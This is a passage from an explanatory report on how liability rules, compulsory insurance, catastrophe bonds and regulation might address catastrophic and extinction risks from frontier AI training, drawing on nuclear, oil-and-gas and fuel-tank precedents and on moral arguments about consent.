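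Trout's model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes the owners of US nuclear plants responsible for damage to the public but limits what they pay. The figures below are for a single accident and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
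|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | The insurers of the plant where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after the accident | $15.0 billion ($158 million per reactor) |
| Surcharge | The same owners | $0.75 billion ($7.9 million per reactor) |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the whole industry pool would take more than six years. In return for the limit, owners give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. Supporters say this arrangement gives victims a secure source of money. Critics call the limit a subsidy that spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents.

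No American nuclear accident has reached the upper layers of coverage. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, the most so far. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the Japanese public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, which would leave Congress to deal with more than $42 billion in remaining damage.

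The Price-Anderson Act is weak evidence that private insurers can carry enormous risks. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells the nuclear liability insurance the Act requires, offers at most $500 million per site, about 3 percent of the total cover. The nuclear industry has promised to pay the rest after an accident.

Weil's scheme has no cap, and its reasoning suggests an objection to one, since the public bears any harm above the cap and Weil expects the largest disasters to cause most of the harm. Suppose a system has a 0.1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion. With a $200 billion cap and full insurance, the developer pays a premium of at least $200 million, and the public bears the other $800 million of expected harm. With neither a cap nor insurance, a developer worth $50 billion expects to pay only $50 million. The public therefore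 loses nothing from a cap set above what the developer and its insurers could have paid anyway, which is where Trout would set it. The harder problem is finding anyone to insure $200 billion, which is 20 times Weil's figure for the largest existing policies.

### Losses beyond private insurance

Trout would fill the gap with public insurance. His companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that developers above a compute threshold pay the government a fee for each training run, and that the government cover the damage if a disaster follows. The fee would depend on the risk, unlike the fees nuclear plants used to pay for their government guarantee, which were based on maximum power output. Trout points out that those fees gave operators no reason to run their plants more carefully.

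Officials would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a regular survey. If the experts saw a 0.01 percent chance that a run would lead to a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. At 1 percent it would be $10 billion. To encourage honesty, respondents would also predict one another's answers, and would earn more for giving answers that proved more common than predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so a respondent's honest answer is the one most likely to prove more common than predicted. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answer when setting its own fee, so that it can't lower the fee by understating the risk.

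This method rewards experts for honesty, but they can still all make the same mistake. Weil's objection to a tax, that nobody can measure AI risk in advance, also applies here. The scheme's great advantage is that the developer pays beforehand, even for a disaster that would leave no one able to collect damages.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a firm causes a catastrophe and runs out of money, the other frontier firms should pay the rest of the damages. If a firm with $50 billion caused $300 billion of harm, its rivals would together owe $250 billion, and a rival with a fifth of that liability would owe $50 billion. Each firm would then have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them. A firm might also take more risk because its rivals would cover some of the damages, so in Friedman's simplest version the firm that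 caused the harm goes bankrupt before the others pay. He worries that this could destroy a lab close to a safety breakthrough or transfer its assets to a less careful owner, and he considers letting the rivals pay earlier, as a loan.

Friedman would divide the bill by riskiness, using a formula with inputs such as compute, parameter count and AI revenue. These inputs measure size better than safety, so a firm that improved its containment would owe no less. Trout finds the same fault in the old nuclear fees. A large enough disaster might also destroy much of the wealth of the firms that were supposed to pay.

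Catastrophe bonds avoid that last problem because investors put up the money in advance. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes extending them to AI. Investors place their money with a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return, called the coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity uses some or all of the money to cover the damage, and the investors lose the amount used.

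Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money each year. Investors want an extra return of four to six times the expected loss for taking on an unfamiliar risk, which brings the coupon to 10 to 14 percent. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. At the top of that range, the $50 million would cover an expected loss of $10 million a year. The five developers would share that $500 million of cover, which is as much as one nuclear site has from its insurers. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

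The bond contract must also define a catastrophe. It could pay out when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow, or after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some limit, which is quick but may be a poor sign of real harm. An AI disaster would also probably push down technology shares, so investors could lose on the bond and their shares at once, which rarely happens with hurricanes. The proposal could still be useful on a small scale, because the coupon would rise and fall with an independent rating of each developer's safety practices, and the price would be public.

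### Evidence from older hazards

In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy bonds, a form of private cover for the environmental costs a bankrupt producer would leave behind. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to measure the effect. Small producers had the most to change, because bankruptcy had protected them from costs that large producers expected to pay. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small producers between the two years before the change and the two years after, but barely changed among large ones. Many small producers cut output, and those with the worst records left the industry. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

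Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly gas stations, to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that charged all owners the same, regardless of how likely their tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher gasoline tax, while Michigan closed its fund and sent owners to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed individual sites over 14 years and found that the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 percent relative to neighboring states that kept their funds. That amounted to more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

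Michigan's owners were insured before and after the change, so the study tests the value of pricing by risk. It is a warning to anyone designing Trout's public scheme, since a legislature could easily charge everyone the same fee. Tanks are also an easy case, because steel rusts in well-understood ways and leaks are common enough for insurers to learn what prevents them.

Liability without compulsory insurance can push hazardous work toward firms that can't pay damages. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that firms' efforts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had raised the number of small US corporations by roughly 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. They inferred this from the growth of small firms in hazardous industries, which is consistent with liability avoidance but doesn't prove why each firm was small. An AI company could put a dangerous training run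 in a subsidiary with few assets. An insurance mandate would remove the reason to do this if the required coverage depended on the model and not on the owner's wealth.

A developer might try to satisfy an insurance mandate with a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Unless the captive passes the risk on to other insurers, it adds no outside money or independent judgment. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would therefore bar pure captives. He argues more broadly that insurance reduces harm when it corrects more carelessness than it adds through moral hazard. Carelessness is greatest when firms are judgment-proof, overconfident or racing each other, and when accidents hurt strangers, who can't respond as customers can by no longer buying the product. He thinks frontier AI fits this description.

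Whether insurers would take the opportunity depends partly on how they compete. Weil expects competition to keep prices in line with risk for reasonably likely harms, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. But an insurer could underprice coverage for rare disasters and win customers for years before the first claim arrived. Trout would rather have a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, cover the few major developers for catastrophic risks only. Trout's argument is the stronger one for catastrophes, and nuclear power offers some support for it. Members of the nuclear utilities' mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. The institute once got a utility's chief executive fired by sharing ignored warnings with the company's board and regulator.

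Cyber insurance is the main counterexample. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the think tank CSIS, cites findings by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and routinely reimbursed ransom payments.

### The insurance market in 2026

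Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risk. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. One filing, by W.R. Berkley, bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. Not every insurer will use its permission to exclude AI damage, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

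Ordinary American insurance policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but that is because the Price-Anderson Act covers those accidents. No such scheme covers the AI harms that policies exclude. The AI exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and a business without coverage may be unable to pay a bystander it hurts.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI, because they can't easily see how their clients use it and one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. A reactor accident is easier to identify and insure because it happens at one known site. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but with limits of only $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover by October 2025, a small fraction of the $10 billion that Weil treats as the present ceiling.

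Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that these worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses beyond what the industry's own money would cover. A July 2026 report by AIUC, other insurers, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, outlines about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. This arrangement would be similar in size to Price-Anderson and far smaller than $200 billion.

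The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Weil objects that auditors who depend on developers for repeat business will be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. He would amend the bill to give the job to insurers, who lose money when they are wrong.

### Paying twice for the same cover

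Strict liability might be a bad bargain for the people it is meant to protect, even with a well-run insurance market. Geistfeld (2026) notes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many potential victims already have insurance, such as health insurance. If developers must also insure against these people's injuries, the public pays twice to cover the same medical bills, through its own premiums and through higher prices for AI products. Strict liability would greatly increase this overlap by making developers pay in many cases where victims could never have proved negligence.

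Strict liability might still prevent some injuries, but in Geistfeld's view, potential victims lose if preventing those injuries is worth less to them than the extra cost of insurance. If the rule prevented $30 million of harm a year but raised the cost of insurance by $50 million, they would be $20 million worse off.

Geistfeld's objection is strongest for ordinary injuries to a developer's own customers, who pay the higher prices. People who never buy an AI product don't pay those prices directly, though businesses that use AI may pass on some of the cost. The overlap is also smaller for losses that people rarely insure themselves, and for a disaster large enough to bankrupt their insurers. The objection is therefore stronger against strict liability for every AI-related injury than against a rule like Trout's, which applies only to catastrophes.

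## Why compensation may not answer a risk of extinction

All the schemes described so far put a price on risk. People who think no price can answer a risk of human extinction may be making any of three arguments, and each needs its own reply. The practical argument is that extinction would leave no plaintiff, court or defendant. The distributive argument is that the money would go to people other than those who bore the risk. The moral argument is that payment cannot replace consent when the loss is death.

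### The price of extinction

Weil would charge developers after near misses, and Trout would charge them before training, so that the money is collected before an extinction. Both charges require an estimate of the loss. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of those deaths would be an expected loss of $80 billion.

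Weil gave AXRP the example of a developer with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion. The developer expects to make $50 billion, and such a small chance of its own destruction hardly reduces that figure. An $80 billion charge would exceed the expected gain. Weil hopes that a developer facing odds like these would wait, perhaps six months, until it had better tools to inspect its models. The practical argument fails for risks this small, provided someone can estimate the risk and the developer has $80 billion.

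The charge soon outgrows anyone's ability to pay:

| Chance of extinction | Total charge | Charge per person alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 80,000 | $1 trillion | $125 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $8 quadrillion | $1 million |

Weil's 2024 paper treats $1 trillion as the limit of what anyone could insure. A developer worth $50 billion would run out of money at a much lower risk of extinction, one in 1.6 million. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that many people put the chance of doom from AI above 10 percent, though they mean the risk from AI development as a whole, not from one system.

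If a court charges a developer more than $1 trillion after a near miss, the developer goes bankrupt without paying most of the sum. A developer that expects this has no financial reason to prefer a one-in-1,000 risk to a one-in-10 risk. If the law instead requires payment before training, the developer can't pay and so can't start. The charge then works as a ban, which a legislature could pass directly.

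These figures include only people now alive. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with a steady population of 8 billion living 80 years each. That adds 100 trillion people. At $10 million each, the charge for a one-in-a-million risk rises to $1 quadrillion, and a risk of one in a billion is enough to reach the $1 trillion limit. If regulators instead discounted future lives by 3 percent a year, as they often discount future money, future people would add only about 40 percent to the original bill.

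Many philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent everything humanity might become. Others doubt that someone who is never born has lost anything. In practice, tort law is consistent with the second view, since a person who is never conceived has no claim. Counting future people makes it harder to put a monetary value on extinction, and it doesn't add anyone who could sue developers.

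### Who gets the money

In Weil's clinical-trial example, 100 injured participants share $2 billion in punitive damages for a catastrophic risk that fell on everyone. Everyone else receives nothing, though an equal split among 8 billion people would give each person only 25 cents. If a legislature sent part of the damages to a safety fund, as Weil suggests, the people exposed would at least benefit from research that might reduce the risk.

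None of this weakens deterrence, which depends on what the developer expects to pay, not on who receives it. But deterrence doesn't address the objection to bearing a risk without compensation. If the prospect of damages leads a developer to cut a risk from one in 100,000 to one in a million before going ahead, everyone is safer but still bears the remaining risk uncompensated.

The obvious alternative is to pay everyone in advance. For a training run with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, each person would get $10. After fifty such runs, each person would have received $500, and humanity would have faced a total risk of about one in 20,000. Finding 8 billion people and delivering the money might cost more than the payments themselves, but it would be harder to determine whether $10 is the right price.

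US regulators base their value of a statistical life mostly on wage studies. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a one-in-10,000 annual chance of being killed at work, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million and on average one of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. But the workers who take such jobs tend to be those who mind the danger least, and they can usually turn the job down, whereas nobody could opt out of an extinction risk.

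People also seem to judge imposed risks more harshly. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from activities it chooses, such as skiing, than from activities imposed on it that bring similar benefits. Psychologists later traced much of this gap to other features of the risks, including dread and the possibility of many deaths at once, both of which apply to extinction.

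A worker deciding how much pay to accept for a dangerous job assumes that other people will survive. The wages can support a family that would survive the worker's death. Extinction would kill the family too, so a price based on one person's death leaves out much of what people would lose.

The wage figure fails for large risks. It implies that an ordinary person would accept a one-in-10 chance of death for $1 million. Some would, but many would refuse at any price, and almost nobody would sell their life outright. For an American facing a one-in-a-million risk, $10 is therefore best read as a minimum. The same method would give a lower figure in poorer countries, where people can afford to pay less for safety, so a developer that followed it would pay a Kenyan less than a Canadian for the same risk of death.

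Even a generous payment for bearing a risk of extinction would not amount to a sale, because everyone shares the risk and a developer can't exempt a person who returns the money. Requiring everyone's agreement would let any one of 8 billion people stop the developer, but without that requirement the developer would be paying people for a risk they had no power to refuse.

### Consent and irreparable loss

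The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why a society should forbid people to violate one another's rights if it could instead let them do so and make them pay full compensation. Full compensation means enough to leave the victim no worse off.

One of his answers is fear. A person who expected full payment for a broken arm would still dread the attack. People who were never attacked would feel the same dread, and no attacker would owe them anything for it. Another answer is that compensation that leaves the victim no worse off gives the whole surplus to the person who did the harm, whereas a victim who could refuse might have held out for more. A developer that expects $200 billion from a training run and pays $80 billion for the risk keeps $120 billion, and the people it endangered never got to bargain for a share of it.

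Nozick also noticed that if nothing can compensate for an injury, a rule that permits the injury only with compensation effectively forbids it. This reasoning applies well to death, but he found it much harder to say how to treat a mere chance of death. Forbidding every act that might kill someone would forbid nearly everything, and he thought the natural-rights tradition gave little guidance on where to draw the line. He considered letting people do some harmless-seeming acts without prior agreement and pay afterward, when negotiating first would cost more than compensating, but he excluded acts that people dread.

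Nozick was clearer about what society owes people whose risky activities it prohibits. If it bans someone with epilepsy from driving, it should compensate them, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. It owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on an unwilling victim. Nozick also meant to exclude unusual manufacturing processes from compensation, and training a frontier model looks more like one of those than like driving. On his principle, a government could probably block a dangerous training run without paying the developer.

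Economists read negligence law as requiring only precautions that cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent. In *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* (2003), the tort scholar Gregory Keating argues that this is too little when the injury is death or something close to it, because no payment restores what the victim lost. He finds two stricter standards already in American law. One requires people to eliminate significant risks, and the other requires them to reduce such risks as far as they can without making the activity unviable. The Supreme Court applied the second standard in a 1981 case, letting the government protect textile workers from cotton dust without showing that the benefits exceeded the costs.

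Suppose a $100 billion precaution would remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The precaution fails a cost-benefit test, because the expected loss from the risk is only $80 billion. Under Keating's second standard, a developer that could survive the expense would still have to take the precaution if the risk counted as significant.

It is unclear whether a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would count as significant, because it lies between two examples the Supreme Court's lead opinion gave in a 1980 case about benzene. The opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of water was plainly insignificant, while a one-in-1,000 chance from breathing gasoline vapor might well be significant. Keating's argument is therefore strongest for larger extinction risks, where the more demanding standard would require a developer to stop if it couldn't eliminate the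 danger.

The usual reply to these arguments is that every society permits small risks of death without asking each person. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, so a drive of 80 or 90 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Nobody could travel, build or heat a house if each stranger could veto the risk. Nozick and Keating both accept this.

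The comparison with driving is a good objection to the view that imposing a risk of death without consent is always wrong, but it does less to justify an AI developer's risk. The driver creates a one-in-a-million chance of roughly one death, while the developer creates the same chance of 8 billion deaths, or 8,000 expected deaths. Road risks are also mutual, and road deaths happen separately, so a country can count them and change its rules.

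One closer precedent is the particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists at CERN concluded in 1999 that the collider was safe, with a risk below about one in 50 million. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, later pointed out that a risk of that size would mean 120 expected deaths, which no laboratory would accept if it had to name the victims. Nobody asked the world's permission to run the collider, but its defenders relied on evidence that the true risk was practically zero, and AI developers can't offer comparable evidence.

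A legislature can authorize risks on behalf of people who never agreed individually, as most societies do for roads and power plants. Congress could do the same for a frontier training run, although it represents only about 4 percent of the people who would die if the run caused human extinction. Legislative approval still answers the moral argument better than a payment does, because it gives some of those people a way to say no.

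### Acting before harm

Shavell set out the standard economic test for choosing between lawsuits and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies know more than regulators about the dangers, and it saves money because courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both conditions would hold in an extinction, because no company could pay for the harm and no one would be left to sue.

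AI companies know more than regulators about their own models, so Shavell's test doesn't rule out liability for smaller harms. He expected the best policy for many risks to combine liability and regulation. In a second paper that year, he showed that a regulator can then set a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because liability gives unusually dangerous firms a reason to exceed it.

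Lawyers debating AI disagree over whether tort law or regulation should lead. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law has an important but subsidiary role. They want it to fill the gap until Congress regulates and to support regulation afterward, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. They say tort law adapts faster than a regulator's rules and is harder for the industry to capture, since lobbyists would have to influence many courts instead of one agency. Once regulators set safety rules, breaking one would count as strong evidence of negligence in a lawsuit.

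One of Van der Merwe and colleagues' objections to relying on liability is especially strong for extinction. Companies respond to the damages they expect to pay, and each makes its own estimate. Suppose five developers are each considering a training run with a true extinction risk of one in 100,000, which amounts to $800 billion in expected damages. If four estimate the risk correctly and the fifth puts it at one in a billion, the fifth expects to owe only $80 million and goes ahead. The company most willing to proceed is therefore the one most likely to have underestimated the risk. For this reason, they would require basic precautions of every developer, regardless of its own estimate. Compulsory insurance would not solve this problem, because no insurer could cover an extinction.

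Ramakrishnan has since become more insistent on regulation. In September 2024, he wrote in The Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature and that the country should build on tort law. By 2026, he thought regulation before harm was "urgently required" because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge. He adds that liability can make a developer more reckless if it faces a judgment it can't pay. With little left to lose, it may race to build a more powerful and profitable system before the case ends. He considers making directors personally liable if they failed to hire independent investigators before a catastrophe, but doubts that any change to liability would be enough.

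Weil has not moved as far. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would defend liability as the central pillar of AI governance. Trout does not regard liability and insurance as a substitute for regulation.

Some of the pressure for rules now comes from a developer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that the government should have legal power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), goes further and proposes a law that would let the government block risky training. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI systems could be used to build stronger ones. Amodei opposes a general pause, which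 he considers infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed some of its own training.

Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The case for letting the government block training doesn't depend on whether Amodei is right, because the government will rarely need that power if the risks are small but will need it badly if they aren't.

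Senate negotiators were considering a narrower power in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The power to block releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which mainly involved an unreleased model. An extinction could also begin before a model is released, so Amodei's focus on training fits the problem better.

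The draft would also override state AI laws. Weil would care a great deal whether that included state tort law, having told AXRP that any new regulation should expressly leave tort claims alone. Others would deliberately trade away some of those claims. Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers could choose to be certified by government-authorized private bodies and, in return, be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection would give companies less reason to improve on the required practices, which is a serious drawback while nobody knows which practices work.

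An agency would have to estimate the same risks as a jury, with less evidence. Weil replies to advocates of regulation that the agency must also decide what developers should do about those risks. He contrasts AI with nuclear power, where engineers know how to run a plant safely. He thinks no rules could ensure the safety of frontier AI, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability.

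This is a good argument against detailed safety rules but a weaker one against a power to block training. An official can refuse a training run without knowing how to make it safe, and refusing takes less precision than setting damages. Estimates of extinction risk of one in 1,000 and one in 10 imply damages that differ by a factor of 100, but both justify stopping the run. For small risks, Weil's argument is stronger, because an official who can only approve or refuse may stop a valuable project that a price on the risk would have made safer.

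Much would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Nobody can currently show whether a frontier training run's risk of extinction is above or below one in 80,000. The government would therefore stop nearly every run if developers had to prove safety, and almost none if it had to prove danger. People may die waiting for medicines that AI would have helped to find if the government stops a safe run, but it can reverse that decision.

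Weil concedes that liability fails where near misses are unlikely, and warns in *The limits of liability* (2024) that a strict American rule might drive development abroad, where US courts would struggle to collect damages. A power to block training could also drive development abroad. Weil proposes a treaty under which countries enforce one another's judgments, but that would not help after an extinction. For that risk, a treaty would have to restrict the training itself.
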